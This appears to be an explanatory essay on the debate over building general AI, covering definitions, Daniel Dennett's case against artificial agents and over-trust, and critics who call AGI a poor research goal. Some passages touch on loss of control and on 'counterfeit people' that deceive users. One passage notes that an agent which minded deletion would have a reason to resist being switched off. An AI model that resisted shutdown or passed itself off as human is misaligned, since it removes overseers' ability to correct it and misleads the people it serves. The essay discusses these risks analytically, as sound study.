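# Whether to build human-level general AI, and the danger of trusting narrow systems as if they were general

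## What narrow, general and strong AI mean, and the three questions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is a computer system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Researchers first set it as a goal in the 1950s, and several of the largest AI companies now say they intend to build it. Some critics think people could not control a general AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought general AI was possible but not desirable, and that the nearer danger was people mistaking much more limited systems for it. Others think building it would do enormous good.

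The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, because writers use the same words for different things. The most confusing term is "strong AI", which has two meanings, and a reader who picks the wrong one will misread Dennett.

### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI performs well on one task, or a small family of tasks, but cannot apply that skill to other tasks. A standard example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go. It got its strength from playing against itself and searching through possible sequences of moves, and none of that strength carried over to chess. Morgan (2018) pointed out in *Yesterday's tomorrow today* that systems of this kind had to start from scratch for each game.

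Watson, the program IBM built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, is another narrow system. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, called its victory a genuine triumph, but one that depended on the quiz's formulaic rules. The organisers had to revise even those rules before Watson could compete. Dennett thought that turning Watson into an agent with many-sided abilities would be like turning a hand calculator into Watson.

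"Narrow" describes the range of tasks an AI system can do, and a narrow system can still be important. In remarks from 2005 that the think tank IEET reproduces, the futurist Ray Kurzweil listed programs that route phone calls, land airplanes and diagnose heart disease, and said civilisation would grind to a halt if they all stopped. A narrow system can also be far better than any human at its one task.

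The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in a conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems at least roughly as complex and fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. The paper was about war, and Gubrud feared that fully automated arms production would push rival states into a new arms race. The term caught on later as the name of a research field. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the idea behind the name came from psychology's "g factor", the common element psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests.

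No definition has become standard since. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that none is likely to, because calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. Anyone who defines AGI is also deciding which abilities are worth having. For instance, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that AGI should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee, while other definitions leave out physical tasks.

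Two definitions matter most for the argument about whether to build AGI. The first is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition tests only output, so it doesn't matter how the system works or whether it can do things nobody would pay for. That is why Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count the wording as a value judgement about work. Some definitions leave out ability altogether. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions two such thresholds, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%.

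Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that narrow technologies can make a great deal of money too. The iPhone has earned billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Their own definition starts from people: an AGI has at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure breadth they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results, and from it they take ten abilities:

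- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

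Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score deserves some suspicion. Other weightings would be just as reasonable. A system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage, which would in effect leave it with amnesia. A score of 100% is also a higher bar than "well-educated adult" suggests, because it requires mastery of everything on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee.

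A system could meet, or nearly meet, either definition and still fail the other. One with no lasting memory might do most office work well if engineers found ways around the gap, for example by feeding it a project's whole history each time it started. It would then go a long way towards meeting the charter's test but fail the breadth test. A system that matched an educated adult on all ten abilities might lack a tax lawyer's specialised knowledge, and it would not need hands to pass the breadth test, so it would still be unable to do a good deal of paid work. Claims that AGI has already arrived therefore depend partly on which definition the speaker is using. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues, for example, that the models of 2024 and 2025 fail the breadth test however well they do on their best subjects, because it requires them to match an adult on all ten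 abilities.

The definition of AGI has also mattered financially, because OpenAI and its investor Microsoft wrote the term into their contract. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause through its revisions. Under one version, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In that version, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

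### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work. By definition, it is much more capable than a general AI, which could about match a competent colleague.

Writers often blur the distinction between AI that matches humans and AI that surpasses them. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, gives "artificial general intelligence" as another name for superintelligence and "strong AI" as another name for AGI. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which goes beyond matching them.

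Gubrud made an argument in 1997 for blurring the line between human-level and superhuman AI. A machine that reasons as well as a person does not get tired or distracted, has direct access to databases and fast calculation, and can be copied without another twenty years of education. Reproducing human intelligence would therefore probably mean surpassing it. That may well be right, but it is a prediction about what happens after people build general AI, and someone who wants human-level AI but fears superhuman AI needs separate words for them.

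### Strong AI, in two senses

The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction between strong and weak AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In that paper, weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. The distinction had nothing to do with how capable a machine was.

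Searle accepted the first view and attacked the second with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The person receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce answers that a fluent reader would accept. The person has carried out the program without understanding any of the conversation, so Searle concluded that carrying out a program cannot be enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his two underlying claims as brains cause minds and "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", which means that rules for handling symbols do not give the symbols meaning.

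Searle concluded that an artificial mind would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain, and that a program alone would not do that. He did not conclude that no machine could think, although people sometimes remember the argument that way. The argument also doesn't limit how well a machine could perform. Searle's objection would still apply to a machine that answered every question in every field correctly.

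The meaning of "strong AI" then changed. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, recast weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that such machines would really be thinking. Russell and Norvig remarked that most AI researchers take the weak version for granted and do not care about the strong one. In the 2005 remarks, Kurzweil used "strong" as the opposite of "narrow", to mean machine intelligence with the full range of human abilities. This usage left out the question of whether the machine understands anything. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred the term "artificial general intelligence" because it avoided confusion with Searle's meaning, according to Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's 2007 article.

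Dennett used the term "strong AI" in both senses, three decades apart. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he was replying to Searle and kept Searle's sense. In his 2019 essay, he used it to mean general artificial intelligence, which he called possible in principle but not desirable.

The older question is still debated, but it is separate. Someone who agrees with Searle entirely can still worry about general AI, because a system can plan a battle without having a mind.

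### Tools and agents

A tool answers or computes when someone asks it to, and pursues no goals of its own over time. A program that translates a paragraph on request is a tool. An agent chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent told to "set up a website for this shop" writes the code, tests it and fixes the faults it finds. The same underlying model can serve as either, depending on what its developers connect it to and how much they let it do unasked.

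This distinction is independent of the one between narrow and general. A program that trades shares all day by itself is narrow but, in a modest way, an agent. A system that only answered questions, but could answer any that an educated person could, would be general and still a tool. Dennett recommended something "rather like oracles", which is close to that second case. Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must act autonomously. OpenAI's charter includes "highly autonomous" in its definition, so a system that only answered questions would not qualify, however many it could answer. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning as one skill among many, so a system that planned only on request could presumably pass.

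Dennett used "agent" more strictly than engineers do, to mean a being that can weigh a reason someone gives it and act accordingly. He held that the machines of 2019 were not agents by that standard. So an engineer who says that AI agents are now in use and a philosopher who says that none exist yet may only be using the word differently.

### Three questions

Arguments about general AI tend to mix up three questions:

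1. Can people build it?
2. Should they?
3. Which danger from AI is the most pressing now?

The first question has two parts, since something can be possible in principle and never happen. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a 2019 public conversation between the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, Chalmers took the side that superintelligence is possible. Dennett said that conscious AI was certainly possible, because people are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots", but added that "we're not going to see it". One reason he gave was that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and better ones than engineers would make. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, expects AI to reach human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks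 if recent trends continue.

An answer to one question does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. The philosopher Kenneth Sayre wrote in 1993 that AI research on the computational approach had "not even a ghost of a chance" of lasting results, and concluded that funders should spend the money on other approaches. His case against building rests on waste, and would fail as soon as the approach began to work. Gubrud, by contrast, thought general AI was feasible within decades and saw a terrible danger in it, yet he proposed arms control and a shared international security system rather than a refusal to build.

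Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, is at the other end. In *Our principles*, he wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. The dangers he names are a handful of companies holding all the power, new pathogens, and cyberattacks. The table sorts three of these people by their answers to the first two questions and gives each person's main worry.

| | People should build it | People should not build it |
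|---|---|---|
| **People can build it** | Altman: power in few hands, pathogens, cyberattacks | Dennett: people mistaking limited AI for general AI |
| **People cannot build it** | No obvious holder | Sayre (of the computational approach only): wasted effort and money |

The empty cell is unsurprising, because few people campaign for something they think is impossible. The worries are less closely tied to their cells than they appear in the table. Altman could share Dennett's worry about over-trust (relying on a system for work beyond its competence, or accepting its output when one should check it) without changing his position on building general AI. Dennett wanted licences for people who operate AI systems, and legal liability for anyone who encourages more trust in these systems than they deserve. A country could pass both laws while racing to build general AI. Many people who agree with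 Dennett that nobody should build general AI would put a different danger first, a loss of control in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their wishes, whereas Dennett regarded talk of AI enslaving humanity as a distracting fantasy.

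## Dennett's argument that general AI is possible but not desirable

Dennett's position grew partly out of an old disagreement with Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who became one of the first prominent critics of AI from inside the field. In his 2019 essay, Dennett recalled never being sure whether Weizenbaum wanted to argue in the 1970s that AI was impossible or that it was possible but evil. Dennett saw no good argument for the first thesis and thought the second too sweeping. He held that general AI is possible in principle but not desirable, and that the AI people can actually build is not evil unless someone mistakes it for general AI.

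Dennett warns against giving machines more authority than their understanding justifies, and he argues against making a machine that would understand as much as a person and act for itself. He set out the warning in a 2015 essay and in the last chapter of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). His fullest case against artificial agents is in "What Can We Do?", the chapter on which the 2019 essay is based. In 2023 he turned to a newer danger, machines that pass for people.

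### How authority passes to machines that do not understand

Dennett said machines have "competence without comprehension", the ability to do something well without understanding what one is doing or why. He credited the idea to Darwin and Turing. In Living on Earth's *Minds, Machines and Evolution* (2017), he explained that natural selection produced the bird's wing by a mindless process. Turing noticed that the people who did calculations for a living, mostly women, didn't need to understand mathematics to do their jobs, so a machine could do the calculations too. Dennett also gave the example of a termite colony, which can build a mound that looks remarkably like Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona without any architect or plan, whereas Gaudí had blueprints and wrote manifestos about them.

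On Dennett's account, comprehension is just many layers of competence built on one another, and it comes in degrees. None of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons understands anything. According to The New York Review of Books, Dennett also held that people do not understand most of what they do to stay alive and cope with one another. He therefore could not agree with Searle that running a program can never be enough for understanding. His argument had to be that the machines of his time lacked enough of the right layers, which could stop being true as machines improved.

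Dennett (2015) argued in *The Singularity* that people hand work to these machines for good reasons. Only a fool, he pointed out, would do large sums on paper when a calculator is faster and almost perfectly reliable, and the same goes for memorising train timetables or navigating without GPS. In medicine, he argued, if a system like Watson makes better diagnoses than human experts, doctors are morally obliged to use it, and a doctor who defies it invites a malpractice suit. He thought each decision made "good local sense" and that the trouble came from their combined effect.

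Dennett saw two human weaknesses that turn sensible delegation into a problem. The first is that people credit machines with understanding they don't have. His standard example was ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In its best-known version, it imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

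Dennett saw something similar with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. In his 2019 conversation with Chalmers, he described taking a teaching assistant to shake Cog's hand. The arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to the robot's shoulder, but it moved smoothly, and the assistant screamed, "It's alive!"

If that is enough to fool people, a system that gives correct medical answers will fool them far more easily. They will ask it to do things it wasn't designed to do, and believe its answers. The doctor in Dennett's example is right to trust the system's diagnoses, but would be wrong to assume that it must also understand related questions, such as whether a frail patient would want the treatment.

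The other weakness is that people lose skills they don't use. Dennett's examples include reading maps, repairing cars and extracting square roots by hand, which he learned at school. He stressed that this loss would leave people helpless in a breakdown. In 2015 he thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society within days. In *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, a 2017 WNYC commentary, the philosopher Alva Noë considered the fear realistic but not entirely new, since people have always depended on technology. He thought the new element might be how densely networks now connect everyone.

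Skill loss also makes a system's errors harder to catch, and this second harm matters more for Dennett's conclusion. Someone who can't read a map can't tell when the route is wrong. A profession that no longer makes its own diagnoses will struggle to notice a system's mistakes, and so to learn which cases the system can't handle. Psychologists have since measured both skill loss and misplaced trust in experiments.

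Together these steps lead, without anyone having to choose it, to what Dennett called the real danger, "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". However, part of the warning would still apply to machines with full comprehension, because only one of the two weaknesses depends on the machines being clueless. For example, people would forget how to read maps just as quickly if a GPS device understood geography perfectly.

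### Why Dennett thought an artificial agent was not worth making

In the conversation with Chalmers, Dennett compared some imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but would cost too much and be foolish to build. He thought a humanlike mind would not make a machine better at its work, and that the systems of 2015 were powerful because they left out human distractions, worries and loyalties. In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*, he held that installing consciousness in a robot would make it more anxious and no more intelligent.

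Dennett thought the project would be harmful as well as wasteful, for a reason to do with responsibility. In the 2019 essay, he described challenging a seminar at Tufts University to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own account, not as a stand-in for its owner. The hard part is that the robot would have to deserve the legal standing of a responsible adult, which small children lack, and not just understand the clauses.

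Dennett thought a robot, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. If it broke its word, locking it up would barely inconvenience it, since it would have no wish to go anywhere, and dismantling it would not kill it if a copy of its software and memories survived. To show how much human morality depends on people having no backups, he imagined that they could make one every week. Someone could then jump off a high bridge on Saturday for the thrill and be restored from Friday's copy.

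People can rely on a stranger's promise partly because the stranger would lose something by breaking it. A being with nothing to lose cannot offer that assurance, so Dennett thought people should not make it a partner. His slogan was that we want "smart tools", not "artificial colleagues". He told Chalmers that a colleague can be a co-author and take moral responsibility for a decision. When someone uses a tool, the responsibility stays with the user.

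Dennett also doubted that anyone could make such an agent safely. Engineers could install its goals from the top down, which he considered brittle and much harder than people think, or let the goals emerge through learning and something like evolution, in which case "we will not be in control". Other writers have developed that worry much further. Dennett treated it more as an aside because he thought such agents were a long way off.

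Many of Dennett's colleagues share his general conclusion. Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025) reports that most of the experts at a symposium in his honour agreed that conscious AI would not be a good thing.

### Wiener, Weizenbaum and Bryson

Dennett wrote "What Can We Do?" for *Possible Minds*, a collection in which 25 writers responded to Norbert Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought that the machines of his day were helpless by themselves, and that the danger was people using them to control other people. Dennett adopted the idea that the problem lies in what people do with machines, and at the Chalmers event he called the book "remarkably prescient in some regards". Unlike the danger Wiener described, though, Dennett's chain of delegation doesn't require anyone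 to seek power, because it can consist entirely of sensible decisions by doctors and drivers.

Dennett accepted Weizenbaum's lesson from ELIZA but not his conclusion. Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as a judge's or a therapist's, whether or not computers could do them. He believed such work called for wisdom and for respect between people, and he had been appalled that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a first step towards automated therapy.

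Dennett thought the limit on what machines should do was their competence, so once a machine is reliably better at diagnosis, refusing to use it is wrong. Weizenbaum thought a machine should not sentence anyone, even if its sentences were fairer than any human judge's. Dennett came closest to Weizenbaum's view when an audience member asked whether AI might solve some problems better than people do. He asked the audience to imagine being charged with a heinous crime and choosing between a jury, a judge and an AI. He said he had deliberately picked a finely balanced example, and he left the question unanswered. If competence were the only limit, the question would be easy, because an innocent defendant should pick whichever is most accurate.

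In "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a conclusion close to Dennett's. She argued that robots are property, that people should build and market them as servants, and that it is wrong to let owners believe their robots are people. She was not defending the enslavement of persons. Dennett also compared machines to slaves in the Big Think interview, reasoning that machines have no feelings. Both thought that humans are responsible for what machines do.

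Dennett and Bryson gave different reasons, most clearly when discussing backups. Dennett held that having a backup disqualifies a robot from being a responsible agent. Bryson wanted manufacturers to guarantee backups so that nobody would have to choose between saving a robot and saving a person from a fire. She reasoned that designers decide what a robot wants and needs, so people would owe a robot something only if someone had chosen to build it that way. The robot would then compete with humans for care and resources. Her argument doesn't depend on whether a robot could keep a promise, so it would still apply if engineers solved Dennett's contract problem.

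### The remedies

Large language models changed the emphasis of Dennett's warning. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he admitted that he had not foreseen them and said he was now devoting almost all his energy to the danger of "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings online. He considered the destruction of trust a greater danger than lost jobs or changes in warfare. He also feared that such software could evolve, because it copies itself accurately and mutates quickly. He compared it to rats and pigeons, which live alongside people but breed outside human control.

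Dennett's earlier and later fears both involve the human weakness that ELIZA exposed. In 2015 he feared that people would trust machines too much. By 2023 he feared nearly the opposite, that after meeting enough fake people, humans would no longer know whether to trust anyone, including each other.

His proposals from 2017 to 2023 come to four:

- Disclosure: anyone advertising an AI system would have to list its known limits and untested gaps, much as drug companies list side effects.
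- Penalties for false human likeness: the 2017 book called for prison for people who make AI that impersonates humans. The 2023 essay, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes, would outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along.
- Licences: the 2019 essay proposed a Turing test in reverse, with the human judge on trial. Nobody could operate a powerful system without first showing that they could find its gaps.
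- Strict liability: under the 2023 proposal, a victim would not have to prove negligence or evil intent.

The first three aim at the habit of crediting machines with too much. Dennett partly blamed that habit on Turing, whose test rewards a machine for deceiving people. The licensing idea makes sense for a hospital with a diagnostic system, but it is harder to see how it would work for a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. None of the four does much about skill loss. In the 2017 book, Dennett distinguished tools that work like a bulldozer, which moves earth for a person who stays weak, from tools that work like a gym machine, which makes the person stronger. He wanted more of the second kind but proposed no law to bring them about.

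Of the proposals, liability has the clearest legal footing. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts cannot look for intent in a machine that has none. They would instead apply objective standards, such as negligence or strict liability, both to AI agents and to whoever uses them. They compare this to the rule that makes people responsible for what human agents do on their behalf. Such a rule can apply even when the machine itself has nothing to lose.

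The ban on fakes drew more disagreement. Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, called it sensible and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law. Marcus later campaigned for one in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, and would also stop chatbots from using the first person. On the other side, Philosophical Disquisitions observed that people create digital simulations of real people for fun, for marketing and to get more work done. A broad ban could prohibit many of these uses.

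Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, doubted Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money. Schliesser argued that forgery mainly threatened the sovereign's power, and that the death penalty for it disappeared once power shifted to parliaments. Schliesser took the risk from fake people seriously but feared that governments would overreact. A surveillance system built to check who is human could also damage trust. This seems a fair worry about enforcement, but it does not count against modest measures such as requiring makers to label their chatbots.

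### Does the case against agents cover general AI?

If the first half of Dennett's argument were false and machines came to understand what they are doing, his warning about clueless machines would no longer apply. His case against artificial agents would still hold, because it already assumes that the contract-signing robot understands every clause.

The second half has a different weakness. It is about agents with a standing of their own, but a general AI could instead be the kind of oracle that Dennett himself recommended. In a related question sent to the Chalmers event, the AI researcher Stuart Russell asked whether there was a middle ground between tools and conscious beings, namely programs that pursue real-world goals with great skill but without consciousness. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems could be unconscious.

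Chalmers thought the danger lay in the middle ground between tools and AI with free will. Dennett used "autonomy" to mean free will, which his lecture *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) describes as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. Chalmers meant only having a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them. He expected money and military competition to push people from tools towards systems with this weaker autonomy. Tesla's navigation software, for instance, first showed drivers a route and later steered the car along it. Dennett answered that if the pressure towards genuinely autonomous AI was irresistible, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

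Dennett had a better reply available, because his argument about promises does not depend on consciousness. An unconscious agent with a backup has, if anything, even less to lose than a conscious one, so the argument also applies to Russell's middle ground. But it follows only that nobody should let such an agent be solely responsible for its actions. A company, which has plenty to lose, could run the agent and accept liability for it, as Ayres and Balkin propose. To conclude that nobody should build the agent, Dennett would need to show that owners could not keep a capable agent under their control, and he never argued that at length.

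### Could an artificial agent have something to lose?

Dennett considered making a machine vulnerable by installing an artificial wanderlust, so that confinement would hurt it. He thought a cunning machine that knew its own workings might disable the wanderlust. Engineers could also try storing an agent's memories in hardware that nobody can copy, or giving it money to forfeit if it broke a contract.

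Something like the last suggestion already works for corporations. A corporation can outlive its founders and can't be jailed, but it can still sign binding contracts because courts can seize its property. So a party doesn't have to be mortal to make a credible promise.

Dennett's best reply is that a corporation has people behind it. Its shareholders lose money when it pays damages, and its directors can go to prison. With no such people behind it, an AI would care about a deposit only if its builders had made it want money, and anyone able to edit that desire could remove it. Dennett acknowledged that builders might make special provision for an AI to be vulnerable, but pointed out that someone might later waive that provision.

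Vulnerability looks possible to engineer, and it would make an agent more trustworthy in one respect, but it would also create problems. An agent that truly minded deletion would have a reason to resist being switched off. On Bryson's view, its builders should also have avoided creating it, because people would have obligations to it.

Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019) raised a different objection, that morality may have grounds other than sanctions. Many people keep promises that nobody could enforce, and perhaps a machine could too. Dennett could grant this and still ask how anyone else would know that a machine was trustworthy. A person's good character is fairly stable, so others can learn about it over years. If someone can alter a machine's values overnight, its record is weaker evidence of what it will do next. This is a serious problem, but better ways of inspecting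 and securing software could reduce it.

### The intentional stance

The remaining objection comes from Dennett's own philosophy. His well-known "intentional stance" means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. For example, a chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can predict its move by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do. Dennett held that when this method reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs. So if people successfully predict a chatbot's behaviour this way, it is hard to see what mistake Dennett could accuse them of.

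One answer is that having beliefs in this sense does not make something a person. Schliesser quotes Dennett's 1971 view that a person is at least an "Intentional system", and points out that the reverse does not follow. We can correctly say that a chess program wants to win without thinking that it deserves an apology for a rude remark. Dennett blurred this distinction in 2023, when he said that treating anything that talks sensibly "as a person" is adopting the intentional stance. His earlier, more careful view gives him the better argument.

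The other answer is that the stance is only as good as its predictions. Someone who took ELIZA for a therapist would expect it to worry about them between sessions, or to notice that they were in danger, and it could do neither. Crediting a machine with too much understanding therefore leads to false predictions, which a well-designed test such as Dennett's licensing exam can expose.

This second answer commits Dennett to changing his mind and saying that a system understands if it passes every test that skilled examiners can devise. He could not object that it was only software. He could still refuse to let it sign a contract, because understanding the clauses would not give it anything to lose.

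## The view that AGI is the wrong goal and distracts from present harm

Dennett argued against building general AI, but he assumed the term described something engineers could aim at. Other critics, many of them AI researchers, doubt that. They think AGI is too vague to be a good target, and that aiming at it leads to poor science and to products nobody can test properly. Some add that talk about AGI's future dangers distracts from the harm AI systems already do. Dennett made a similar complaint, but these critics worry less than he did about misplaced trust and more about biased decisions, faulty products and the power of a few companies.

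### Overrated progress and products that don't work

The diagnosis is older than ChatGPT. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asked why the field keeps swinging between periods of optimism and heavy investment and periods of disappointment. One reason, Mitchell thought, is that researchers understand intelligence poorly and make four mistaken assumptions:

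- Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
- Tasks that people find easy are easy for machines too.
- Words like "read" and "understand" accurately describe what programs do.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body.

The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) includes Mitchell's example of how words can mislead. When a program extracts information from a text, people naturally say it is reading, and then credit it with a human reader's abilities. Mitchell was describing professionals, who were making the same kind of mistake as ELIZA's users.

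The first assumption was plainly wrong about programs like AlphaGo, but it is less clearly wrong about language models, which learned many skills from training to predict text.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the more practical complaint that AI systems already in use often do not work. They argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers ask whether a system is ethical without first asking whether it works. Suppose an employer uses a program to predict which applicants will do well, and its predictions are no better than chance. Even if an auditor made sure that it rejected men and women at equal rates, it would still be useless to the employer and unfair to the people it turned down.

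Raji and colleagues studied cases of harm and sorted the failures into four groups: tasks no system could do, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do. They thought more remedies become available once regulators ask whether a product works. Consumer law, for instance, has long dealt with sellers' false claims.

Raji's question still applies, even though AI systems can do far more now than in 2022. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy on two benchmarks rose dramatically, while their reliability, which includes getting the same result every time and failing in ways that people can undo, rose by only five or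 ten percentage points.

An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail at any task 30% of the time without warning, which would make it close to useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it looked at could distinguish between the two cases.

### Six traps

By 2025 the complaint had become a direct argument against AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals. They claim that AGI makes each of these problems worse, but not that it created them.

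1. Illusion of consensus: a shared word hides disagreement about the aim. Journalists and marketing departments write about AGI as if everyone knew what it was, though researchers disagree about what one would look like. Computer scientists who study fairness, by contrast, now widely accept that people mean incompatible things by it.
2. Supercharging bad science: vague concepts make claims hard to refute. One research team treated a model's ability to connect particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
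3. Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. Some proposals to define "universal intelligence" do this.
4. Goal lottery: luck or incentives decide what the field pursues. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades, while industry put its money into "expert systems" that followed hand-written rules.
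5. Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. "General" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including coping with many tasks and coping with unfamiliar data, and most papers never say which they intend.
6. Normalised exclusion: the people who will live with a system have no say in its goals. Image recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after it came to light.

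Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers pursue many specific goals instead of the single goal of AGI, and that other disciplines and the people AI affects have a larger say in choosing them. One way to pursue many goals would be to spread computing power across different approaches to AI. They suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if researchers insist on a single overarching aim, though this is hardly more specific than AGI.

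Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would drop AGI even if a better definition could avoid all six traps. They discuss a 2023 proposal to grade AI systems by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars, and to attach particular risks to the levels, and they admit that work of this kind might avoid the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" will encourage utopian and apocalyptic thinking however carefully anyone defines them.

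Their examples show that the traps are real, but most don't show that aiming for AGI makes them worse. The gorilla labels and the neglect of deep learning had little to do with AGI. Generality debt is the exception, since a developer who wants to build a system for everything has an obvious excuse for not saying what it is for. Their argument is also about what researchers should aim for, so it gives no reason to forbid AGI if a company is about to build it anyway.

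AI researchers as a whole seem to hold a milder view. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field. Of these, 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that a notable minority wanted to halt AGI research until someone finds a way to control such systems fully, while the majority either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

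Those are two different reasons, and someone who thinks a halt is unenforceable might still want one. The sample also leans heavily towards academics, so it is weaker evidence of the views of people at companies trying to build AGI. The panel finished its work in early 2025, before most of the recent progress.

### Testing a system with no defined scope

Generality debt undermines safety testing, a problem that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres pointed out in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A lift manufacturer, for example, can state the maximum load, test the lift with more than that, and warn people not to exceed it. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the argument, nobody can do this for a system whose makers advertise it as a "universal algorithm for learning and acting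 in any environment", because it has no standard operating conditions. However many tests it passes, a user could still give it a task that resembles none of them. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

This is a stronger argument than the complaints about vague definitions, because it would hold even if everyone agreed on what AGI means. But it doesn't quite show that general systems must go untested. An ordinary computer can run any program, so regulators approve the particular program that controls an aircraft or a pacemaker. They could similarly approve a general AI for one use at a time. That would work only if its developer didn't also sell it for everything else, and it wouldn't be enough for an agent that might act outside the approved task.

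The rest of Gebru and Torres's paper is about motives. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism (enhancing humans through technology) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). They argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from this way of thinking, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They say that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive, and that AGI's builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

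An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is good, and people can want AGI for money or medicine without belonging to any of these movements. The charge about accountability doesn't depend on this history, because a court couldn't easily check whether a company had kept a promise to benefit all of humanity.

### AI as normal technology

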